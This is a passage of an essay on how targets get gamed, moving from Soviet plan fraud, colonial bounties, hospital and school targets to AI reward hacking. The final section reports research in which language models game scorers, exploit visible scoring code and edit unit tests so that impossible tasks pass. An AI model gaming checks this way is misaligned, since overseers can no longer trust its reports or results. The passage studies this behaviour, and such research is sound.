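The evidence from practice is weaker than the theory. Holden wrote in his column in The Conversation that Britain's National Health Service first rewarded short waits at the expense of good outcomes, and then good outcomes at the expense of short waits. It then happened upon keeping the criterion vague, he wrote, and achieved both. The journal article cites only a recommendation to make the assessment of hospitals more random, which isn't evidence that randomness works. Its example of American law schools is more concrete. *U.S. News* published the exact weights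 in its rankings, and schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates. The magazine later said it would no longer fully disclose its method.

### Objections to hiding the criterion

One objection is that hidden criteria are unfair, because people can't aim for a standard they don't know. Well-connected applicants also find out more than others, as in the experiments on loan requests. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, which limits how much a lender, for example, could hide.

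Björkegren and colleagues object to randomised rules because people should know how an organisation will judge them. Defenders of secret checks and coin tosses can reply that these hide very little, since the driver knows the speed limit and the fire crew knows both tasks and both possible rates. This reply doesn't answer a complaint about unequal pay. If the city tosses a separate coin for each crew, two crews that each do three units of drills and one of inspections may earn 30 roubles and 10 roubles for the same work.

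Hidden criteria are also hard to contest. A fireman who doesn't know how the city calculated his bonus can't show that it made a mistake, or that the chief favoured his nephew's crew. The city can meet this objection without losing anything by publishing the full calculation afterwards, including the result of the coin toss, because last month's toss doesn't help anyone predict the next one. A school with a secret cut-off would have to change it every year if it published it, because next year's parents would read it.

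The strongest objection to secret formulas is the practical one, that people eventually learn hidden criteria. The school's families didn't need to learn the exact cut-off for the secrecy to do harm, and a principal can't allow for guesses it doesn't know about. But if the fire chief tosses a fair coin to choose which task to pay for, a crew that knows everything about the procedure still can't tell which task will pay. If he chooses the task himself, the crews can study his habits, and if he usually picks drills, they will soon stop inspecting chimneys.

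## Targets in Soviet planning, colonial bounties, hospitals and schools

In the best-known stories about perverse incentives, the people involved know the criterion. Soviet factory directors knew their monthly targets, people in Hanoi knew what the city paid for a rat's tail, and English hospitals knew that the government counted patients who waited more than four hours. The evidence for these stories varies widely. Archives document false accounting in Soviet industry and the bounty in Hanoi, and statistical studies cover English hospitals and Chicago schools. But the story of the useless Soviet nails seems to go back to a cartoon, and nobody has traced the Delhi cobra story to a record from the time.

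People in these stories respond to the criterion in four ways. Some shift effort from work that doesn't count to work that does. Some change the product so that the same work scores higher. Some create the thing being counted just to raise the count, as the police accused the Ragusa squad of doing with emergencies. Others work as before and falsify the record.

### The plan and the bonus

From the end of the 1920s, the Soviet government ran its economy by targets. Planners gave each ministry and region a quota, which the ministries and local authorities divided among factories and farms. Industrial quotas were usually in roubles, with each product valued at a fixed "plan price", while quotas for food and timber were in weight or volume. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports that a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus of 20 to 50% of his basic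 salary, and sometimes as much as 200%.

Suppose a director earns 1,000 roubles a month and gets a bonus of 300 only if he fulfils 100% of the plan. Going from 90% to 91% earns him nothing, but going from 99% to 100% earns him 300 roubles. A director who was close to the target at the end of the month would therefore try to get the last point any way he could. One who had reached only 80% had no financial reason to try for 85%, unless he was prepared to report the remaining 15% falsely.

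Much of the result was outside a director's control. Supplies might not arrive, and the planners might change the quota. Cliff's *Russia*, a Marxist critique of the Soviet system that draws heavily on Soviet newspapers, cites a plant in Baku whose production plan changed fifteen times in 1954. Directors protected themselves by asking for more materials than they needed and hiding the surplus. Harrison's cases include a textile factory near Vladimir that met its plan with equipment the planners had not authorised, and an Uzbek cotton farm that overstated its yields by growing cotton on undeclared land.

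### The ratchet

Planners based each new target mainly on what a factory had already achieved, so a good result made the next target harder. Economists call this the *ratchet*. According to Cliff, the Kornevskii brick plant cut its baking time per batch to 9.8 hours in 1954, when the industry average was 12.4. Its target for 1955 was 9.7 hours. The plant then ran short of raw materials, missed its plan for the first quarter and was listed as a lagging enterprise, although it was making more bricks relative to its equipment than similar plants that had met their plans.

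An invented example shows why a sensible director would avoid this. His bonus is 300 roubles for meeting a monthly target of 100 tonnes, plus 20 for each tonne above it. His factory usually makes 102 tonnes, but in a lucky month it can make 108. If he delivers all 108, he earns 460 roubles and the planners raise the target to 108. He then misses it in every ordinary month and gets no bonus. If he delivers only 100, he earns 300 roubles every month and can hide the other 8 tonnes for a month when supplies fail.

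The ratchet can reduce output even when every production report is true. The state receives the 100 tonnes the director reports but doesn't learn that the factory could have made more. The ratchet also discourages managers from adopting new methods, because planners build any saving into the next target. A Moscow party secretary complained that many managers were "clinging firmly to obsolete equipment".

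The false reports in the archives also suggest that directors feared the ratchet. In the sixteen cases where Harrison found the claimed figure, the lowest was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%, even though directors who invented output could have claimed more and Soviet rules rewarded exceeding the plan. Directors may also have kept their claims modest to avoid attention.

### False accounting in the archives

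Russians called the fictional goods that managers added to their reports *pripiski*, or add-ons. Harrison studied summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. Among the cases with a recorded figure, the fraud averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations.

The mildest method was to borrow output from the following month. Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk told Moscow that it had met its plan for August 1943 in full, but it did not finish the August tanks until 15 September. At the end of September, it still had 44% of that month's plan to produce. The regional party secretary told the director to make up the difference by 5 October, and on 2 October the factory reported 100.3%. The scheme probably failed because the minister congratulated the factory on third prize in a national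 competition, and the workers, who knew they had not earned it, started to grumble.

The tanks were eventually built. Other managers passed off unfinished goods as finished ones. In the last days of 1960, officials in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats that lacked floors, plastering, water or heating, and some had no roof. Repairs to the housing that the city had added in 1959 cost 11 million roubles.

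The most elaborate frauds were in farming. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes, which the farms were supposed to store until spring. The state paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne, and if they did not deliver, they would have to buy the potatoes back at the retail price of 700. In spring the farms had no potatoes to send, so they paid 1.4 million roubles, 720,000 more than they had received. On paper, the farms had met their quota and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tonnes at the planned margin, but workers in eastern Ukraine went hungry.

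In the Krasnyi Kholm district, north of Moscow, the state counted real dairy products twice. Farms there were falling short of their 1958 quota of 38.4 tonnes, so local officials had a dozen farm managers pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products in the shops of Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these to the state for less than they had paid. This took one and a half tonnes of food from townspeople and met about 4% of the quota.

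These records show that the fraud happened and how it worked, but they are a poor guide to how common it was. Emigrants who had worked in Soviet enterprises told Western researchers that small deceptions were routine and large ones rare, whereas the files contain mostly large ones. Harrison concludes that almost none of the small ones reached the files. His rough estimate draws on surveys of scientists, in which about 2% admitted fabricating data and 34% admitted lesser malpractice. On similar assumptions, perhaps one small Soviet fraud in a thousand would have reached the files, but nobody knows how closely Soviet managers resembled scientists.

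The authorities had reasons not to investigate false reports too closely. Regional officials needed the factories and farms below them to report success, so they often joined in the deception. After a secret decree in July 1946, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted over four months and sentenced four to death. But such campaigns were short, and four out of five cases proven by party investigators ended with a transfer to another post or a milder penalty. Harrison suggests that experienced managers were too scarce to lose, and that tolerating a false report could be easier than admitting that the plan was impossible.

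At the end of 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in Ryazan province, promised spectacular results, and other regions followed. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and officials counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces. The false figures in Ryazan grew too large to hide, and the scandal became public in 1961. Larionov shot himself, and a new decree made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison.

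Harrison argues that consumers would have been worse off in the long run if Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more livestock. Falsifying the record can do less damage than honestly meeting a bad target.

Rewards for meeting targets may encourage false accounting in market economies too. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of companies in more than fifty countries. Among companies where senior executives' pay did not depend on performance, 6.6% reported accounting fraud. The figure was 10.5% where performance determined up to half of their pay, and 15.5% where it determined more than half. The companies may also have differed in size or industry, so pay may not explain the whole difference.

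### The same work at a higher price

A Soviet factory with a target in roubles could also meet it by making its products look more valuable. Harrison and Kim (2006) explain in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* that planners could usually stop a factory from raising the price of an existing product, but they based the price of a new or modified product largely on the costs the factory reported.

Suppose a factory has to produce 1 million roubles' worth of pumps and each pump has a plan price of 1,000 roubles, so it needs to make 1,000 of them. If it adds a valve and persuades the planners that the new model is worth 1,250 roubles, it needs to make only 800. The state loses nothing if the new pump is 25% better, but if the valve is useless, real output has fallen by a fifth and the factory can still report that it met its plan. The economist Joseph Berliner called such changes "simulated" innovation.

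This could account for part of the Soviet Union's recorded growth. Harrison and Kim compare official figures for 1951 to 1987 with estimates by the CIA, which tried to remove hidden price rises.

| Branch of industry | Official growth a year | CIA estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6 points |
| Chemicals | 10.6% | 7.8% | 2.8 points |
| Light industry | 5.4% | 4.3% | 1.1 points |
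| Fuels | 5.6% | 5.5% | 0.1 points |

Compounded over 36 years, the official growth rate for machinery would multiply output by about 46, and the CIA's by about 7. The gap is widest for machinery, as one would expect if product changes caused it, because a factory can redesign a machine much more easily than a mine can redesign coal. Some critics dispute the CIA's figures, and it is hard for anyone to separate better machines from merely more expensive ones.

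Machinery output grew quickly even by the CIA's estimate. Roubles of output became a worse guide to real output, so the information claim from the first section is well supported here. The harm claim is not well supported, because nobody knows how much the same factories would have produced without targets.

### The useless nails

In a famous story about Soviet planning, a nail factory with a target for the number of nails makes only tiny ones. When the planners switch the target to weight, it makes only huge ones.

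The earliest known version seems to be a 1954 cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*. It shows a factory's entire output as one gigantic nail. A worker asks who needs such a thing, and the boss replies that what matters is that they have fulfilled the plan. The cartoon makes fun of a target set by weight, but it shows no tiny nails and no change of target.

*Newsweek* published those details in 1957 and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. It wrote that the factory had never made medium-sized nails because neither target rewarded them. Some accounts date the cartoon to around 1960, which would make *Newsweek* the earlier source. In Time's *Russia* (1964), the factory no longer had a name or a location, but the story had gained a joke that a target in roubles would give Russia its first "Solid Gold Nail Factory".

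The cartoon does not show that the factory existed, but it is some evidence that people thought targets by weight led to absurd products, since the joke relied on readers recognising the problem. In *Конструирование негативного имиджа «хозяйственника» на страницах журнала «Крокодил» в 1953–1964 гг*, Клинова and Трофимов (2017) studied how *Krokodil* created a negative image of economic managers in those years. They found that the magazine focused most on practices that harmed the state, such as mismanagement and bureaucracy. The state censored the press, and blaming managers was convenient for the people who set the targets.

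The evidence is better for less absurd products. The economist Alec Nove, for example, called it notorious that such targets made Soviet sheet steel too heavy and thick. Time also describes the Moscow Cable Factory, whose staff cut its copper consumption by 260 tons. Its plan for 1963 required it to supply 590 tons more waste metal than it could deliver without deliberately making scrap. The factory missed the scrap quota and was fined $102,000. This is a clearer perverse incentive than the nails, since the factory lost money by being less wasteful, but the source is still a magazine report rather than a document from the factory.

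The joke about gold nails comes closest to what Harrison and Kim found. Many important Soviet targets were set in roubles, and factories favoured products with a high plan price.

### Rats in Hanoi and cobras in Delhi

The historian Michael Vann found the story of the Hanoi rats in French colonial records and told it in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). The French had built sewers under the European quarter, and rats thrived in them. In 1902, as worry about plague grew, the authorities sent hired rat-catchers into the sewers, who killed more than 20,000 rats on one day in June. The rats kept coming, so the city offered the public a bounty of one cent for each rat. It asked only for the tail, so that officials would not have to dispose of the bodies.

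Officials then began seeing live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tail and letting the rat go, so it could breed and produce more tails. Others brought rats in from outside the city, and health inspectors discovered people on the outskirts raising them. The authorities ended the bounty.

The catchers' two tricks exploited different weaknesses in the rule. The city could have stopped people from releasing tailless rats by requiring whole bodies, but breeders could have supplied those too. Paying for dead rats rewards anyone who can obtain rats cheaply, whether or not the rats were ever in the sewers.

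Vann has strong evidence for the bounty and for the tricks people used to collect it. But nobody counted the live rats, so the evidence can't show whether Hanoi ended up with more of them than it would have had without a bounty. Some people presumably earned their cent by killing a sewer rat, as the city intended.

In the story of the Delhi cobras, a British official offers a bounty for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it. When the official cancels the bounty, the breeders release their now worthless snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous with his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001).

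British authorities in India paid rewards for dead snakes in the nineteenth century, so a bounty in Delhi is plausible. There is no good evidence that people bred cobras for the bounty or later released them, and the usual versions of the story give no date, rate or official's name. The release is the least likely part, since a breeder with no further use for his cobras could kill them more safely than release them near his home. Without the release, the story would be much like Hanoi's, with a wasted bounty and no proof that the problem grew.

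### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005, the British government gave each of the trusts that run England's hospitals and ambulance services a rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, and managers of failing trusts could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

One target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the department was ready for them, because the clock started only when they came in. Ambulances were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and at some services suspiciously many recorded times fell just under that limit. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times.

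Shifting effort could hurt patients even when the figures were accurate. An eye hospital in Bristol had a target for how soon it saw new patients but none for follow-up appointments, so it postponed the follow-ups. A doctor there estimated that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result.

Reported waiting times still improved, with the share of emergency patients who stayed longer than four hours falling from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the figures.

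Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested for the side effects in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), using data from 155 hospital trusts. If hospitals had met the emergency target by neglecting other work or treating patients badly, other figures should have worsened at the trusts where emergency waits fell. Kelman and Friedman found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted.

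The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood collected examples from several targets, including ambulance times and eye appointments, while Kelman and Friedman studied only the emergency departments. Bevan and Hood's examples may also be real but not typical. If five of the 155 trusts had seriously neglected their other patients, it would have mattered a great deal to those patients but hardly changed the average.

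Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) that the four-hour target shortened waits by around twenty minutes for the patients it affected. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients to wards, which was expensive and may sometimes have been done only to meet the target. But deaths among these patients fell by 14%, which the economists attribute mainly to the shorter waits.

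### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

In 1996, Chicago began to hold back pupils who scored badly on a standardised test and to put schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached the national norm. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt tried to estimate how many teachers responded by changing their pupils' answers. Few teachers would admit to this, so Jacob and Levitt looked for signs of it in the test results from 1993 to 2000.

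A teacher who fills in pupils' test answers leaves two kinds of trace. First, the class's scores jump in one year and fall back in the next, because the pupils learned less than their answers suggest. An excellent teacher can also produce a jump, but her pupils keep most of the gain. Second, the answer sheets show odd patterns. Many pupils may share the same run of answers, because the teacher saved time by changing the answers to the same block of questions on each sheet. Pupils may also get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

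Either sign can turn up by chance, so Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms with both. Suppose a city has 10,000 classrooms, and researchers list the 500 with the strangest scores and the 500 with the strangest answers. If the two signs are unrelated in honest classrooms, about 25 will be on both lists by chance. If 125 are on both, cheating probably explains about 100 of them. The researchers can't say for certain which 100, but they can estimate how common cheating is.

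Using Chicago test results, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because their method misses teachers who correct only a few scattered answers. They also found that cheating increased when the stakes rose.

In 2002, the school system let them check the method by retesting more than a hundred classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms they suspected of cheating, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers mostly kept those gains. Few studies of gaming have had their method tested so directly.

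The estimate covers only falsified answers. It would miss a teacher who dropped science to practise for the reading test, or one who taught reading better because of the new rules, so it can't show whether Chicago's pupils learned more or less than they would have without the stakes.

### Sorting the responses

| Case | Main response | Kind of evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet add-ons | Falsifying the record | Archives | How common they were |
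| Dearer Soviet machines | Changing the product | Archives and growth statistics | True growth in output |
| Useless nails | Changing the product | Satire, then press retellings | Whether the factory existed |
| Hanoi rats | Producing the thing counted, falsifying the record | Archives | Whether the number of rats rose |
| Delhi cobras | Producing the thing counted | Untraced anecdote | Whether anyone bred or released cobras |
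| English health targets | Shifting effort, falsifying the record | Inspections, testimony and statistical studies | How much of the reported gain was real |
| Chicago tests | Falsifying the record | Statistical study, checked by retests | Smaller-scale cheating and the effect on learning |

Falsification may look like the most common response partly because it is the easiest to prove. A false report contradicts some fact, such as an empty potato store or a pupil's score on a second test. Other responses can leave the record accurate. An auditor could have confirmed every new appointment at the Bristol eye hospital without learning about the postponed follow-ups, and a count of dead rats could be accurate even if people had bred some of them for the bounty.

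Shifting effort is also the hardest response to judge, because moving effort towards the measured work is often the purpose of a target. The government wanted English hospitals to focus more on emergency waits. The shift is a problem only if the loss from neglecting other work outweighs the gain, so a study has to measure both.

One criterion can produce several responses, depending on what each agent can do. Under Soviet targets, a machine builder could redesign his product to raise its price, but a farm short of potatoes could not do the same. This may partly explain why the large schemes based on fictional or double-counted deliveries occurred almost entirely in the countryside.

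### What untraced stories do to the general claim

The Soviet archives, the Hanoi records and the Chicago retests are enough to establish that people game targets in very different societies and kinds of work, even without the stories about the nails and the cobras.

Untraced stories do more harm to estimates of how often and how badly targets fail. A hundred books that repeat the cobra story provide only one unverified case, but a reader who keeps seeing it may feel that the evidence is growing. People also choose which stories to repeat, which can mislead readers even if every story is true. Suppose that 1,000 organisations adopt a target, and it backfires badly in 50 of them. If writers retell 40 of the failures and 10 of the other 950 cases, readers will see the target backfire in four out of five stories, when the true rate is one in twenty.

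People also tend to retell stories of complete reversal, such as those of the cobras and the firemen, in which the principal gets the opposite of what he paid for. In the better-documented cases, people often did some of what the principal wanted along with some gaming. Chelyabinsk's tank factory delivered its tanks, though two weeks late, and English emergency patients did wait less. Someone who expects a complete reversal may miss smaller gaming, such as postponed eye appointments, or may abolish a target that was doing more good than harm.

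A weak example can also discredit a sound claim. A manager who learns that nobody can trace the cobra story to a source may decide that warnings about targets are folklore, although the Hanoi rat bounty is documented and illustrates nearly the same point. To find out how often targets backfire, researchers have to start from a list of organisations that had targets, as Kelman and Friedman did with English hospitals, and include those where nothing memorable happened.

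## AI systems trained and tested against a score

Developers can retrain an AI system with more or less pressure on the same score and check at each stage how well it meets the intended goal. Researchers have therefore been able to plot a Goodhart effect as a curve. This would be very hard to do for a hospital or a fire brigade, and nobody could rerun the Soviet economy without targets to see what its factories would have made.

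When an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it *reward hacking*. In a well-known early case, a program trained to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, gives each possible response some probability. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, the model produces several responses to a task, and a scorer rates them. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the others less likely, and the cycle repeats.

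The scorer can be a fixed test, such as whether code gives the right results. It can also be a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on people's past choices to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

Suppose a model pads 10% of its answers, and padded answers score higher than plain ones. If each round of training multiplies the odds of padding by 2.7, the share of padded answers rises to 23%, then 45%, 69% and 86%. The model needs no information about the scorer for this to happen, just as slow crews could become the majority in a fire service without knowing that the city rewarded slowness. Unlike separate fire crews, however, a model's responses all depend on the same weights, so rewarding padded answers about cooking may also lead to padded answers about law, which nobody scored.

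A model can also reason about how someone will grade it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model can see the tests its code has to pass, it may plan how to pass them without doing the work. The boat-racing program could not have done this. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played.

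The two processes can combine, since training may strengthen a habit of planning for the grader if that habit scores well. But a system shaped only by a score will mostly repeat what has worked before, while one that reasons about grading may find a way to raise an unfamiliar score on the first attempt.

### Plotting the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how much optimisation is too much. Asking people for thousands of judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Here the proxy's score is the measure and the gold score is the goal.

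They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n sampling changes which responses come out without changing the model's weights.

Gao and colleagues put both on one scale using the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from where they started. If p is a response's new probability and q its old one, the KL divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all responses. It is zero for an unchanged model. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives the first one 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. They used its square root, d, which is about 0.61 in this example.

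They found that the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the gain wears off. For example, if best-of-n sampling has α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values), the gold score at distance d is R = d − 0.2d², which changes at a rate of 1 − 0.4d per unit of distance. That rate reaches zero at d = 2.5, where the score peaks at 1.25. The score then falls, returning to zero at d = 5.

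For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out how many responses each distance takes.

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Choosing from ten responses brings almost three quarters of the possible gain. The gain would fall to zero only at 200 billion responses, so with these values best-of-n sampling would never in practice do worse than no selection. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each step starts from the model that the previous step changed.

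The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β, which is always about 2.7 times as far from the start. For best-of-n sampling, the return to zero is exactly twice as far from the start as the peak. α and β differ between the two methods, so putting the same numbers into both formulas would not be a fair comparison. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

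Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 responses, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score declined later with larger proxies. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a language model five times as large gained less when optimised against the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

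Regressional failure alone can't explain the decline, because with normally distributed errors the best-scoring response is still the best choice. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mostly to extremal failure. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, a proxy may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any the proxy learned from. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

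A flaw in people's own judgement would not show up as a decline in this experiment. If people prefer answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will score those answers higher too. The curves show how the two scorers diverge, but not how far either is from what people actually need.

### What later experiments added

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in these methods, even though they have no proxy score to exploit. The reinforcement learning curve fitted them as well, with about half the typical error of a simple quadratic. This paper also used a stand-in for quality, which was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

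*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as sampling gets more selective. The reward may rise and then fall, but it may also fall from the start, or fall first and rise later. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), therefore goes too far when it calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of sampling methods.

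In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a training experiment on legal reasoning, accuracy dropped almost at once while the score rose. The model answered 50% of 84 test questions correctly after 15 training steps and 33% after 45. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and correctly answered only 4 that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the recorded KL divergence was only about 0.007, a d of less than 0.1. Gao and colleagues had cautioned that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal, so a limit on KL divergence that is safe in one setting may be useless in another.

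In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. In their mathematical model, the greatest possible gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly that logarithm, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. More data raises the possible gain slowly, and even if every comparison were relevant to every task, their upper limit on the gain would be only about 37% higher with 300,000 comparisons than with 600.

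They tested this by training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a large gold model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which fits better. Growth in proportion to the amount of data explained only 57%, which rules it out. However, the researchers found each peak by checking the gold score, and a developer with only human preferences could not do this cheaply.

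Developers can also stop partway, collect fresh preferences and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from eight rounds to sixteen therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey likewise reports that retraining slows the problem, but that each further round helps less.

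### Why a safe reward is so hard to define

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as *unhackable* if no change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. Such a proxy would be safe to optimise however hard one tries.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has to pick a fixed list of rooms, this reward is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but switching from one list to another never raises its reward while lowering the owner's score. If the reward counts only the attic, however, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even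 though the owner gets one point less.

Even the first reward fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 95% of the time. On average, the robot earns 1.95 and the owner gets 2.95. If it instead always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, its reward rises by 0.05 to 2, while the owner's falls by 0.95 to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when every randomised way of behaving is possible. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, and a reward that is the same whatever the agent does, like a fireman's flat salary. Expected reward adds up in proportion to how often the agent does each thing, so unless the two rewards weigh everything in the same proportions, the agent can raise the proxy and lower the true reward by trading a little of one thing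 for a lot of another. This can happen even among behaviour that already scores close to the maximum, as with the robot. If the agent can behave in only a finite number of ways, useful unhackable rewards exist.

Almost every practical reward is hackable in this sense, but we can infer little from this about how often hacking will happen, because the definition requires only that a harmful change exist, not that training be likely to find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. For example, it counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could neglect the dishes to solve climate change. They cite a study of hand-made proxies in which optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings.

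*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding standard, counting a system as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the behaviour it started from. On the invented curve above, this happens only beyond d = 5. Between d = 2.5 and d = 5, further optimisation lowers the true reward, but the model still does better than it did at the start. This is the difference between the shortfall claim and the harm claim from the first section, and people who say that a model "reward hacks" may mean either.

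### What METR found in 2025

Gao and colleagues' models produced text that a proxy happened to overrate. More recent models also write and run programs, so they can interfere with the test itself. METR's 2025 report describes what OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did on HCAST, a set of mainly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one task there, o3 eventually hacked the reward in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked RE-Bench more because it could see the whole scoring program. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and o3 worked with different supporting software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the criterion.

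These figures may be too low, because neither of METR's methods for finding cheating was close to complete. METR inspected unusually high scores and had another model flag suspicious runs, and people then checked the results. When METR compared the two methods on an older model, both found the same two cases, flagging found two more, and inspecting high scores found one that flagging had missed.

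METR also tested whether o3 could tell that it was cheating. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks the story was contrived enough for the model to see through.

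METR pays its human testers more for better scores, yet it knows of only one who cheated in a way similar to the AI systems. The testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

Judging whether a high score came from cheating often takes an expert. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks with no honest solution. It takes programming tasks from two existing collections and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the program rejects 7. The models were told to follow the instructions, so any program that passed the tests must have violated the instructions.

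On the harder collection, which involves repairing real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a single wrong test. It passed 54% when the tasks included both a correct test and one that contradicted it. On the simpler collection, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with a single wrong test. Most Anthropic models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

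The wording of the task mattered far more than in METR's experiment. In one set of simpler tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The looser instructions already forbade changing the tests, so the extra prohibition is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The stricter instructions also gave the model an acceptable way to fail. On the harder tasks, letting GPT-5 flag a problem and quit cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option reduced the rate much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

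Some of the highest rates may reflect confusion. The loosest instructions asked the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, and a programmer given those contradictory instructions might reasonably assume the description was out of date. Confusion is a less likely explanation when the model has been told to stop if it finds a faulty test.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. The tests had given the models useful information about the goal as well as a way to cheat.

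### Newer models and different yardsticks

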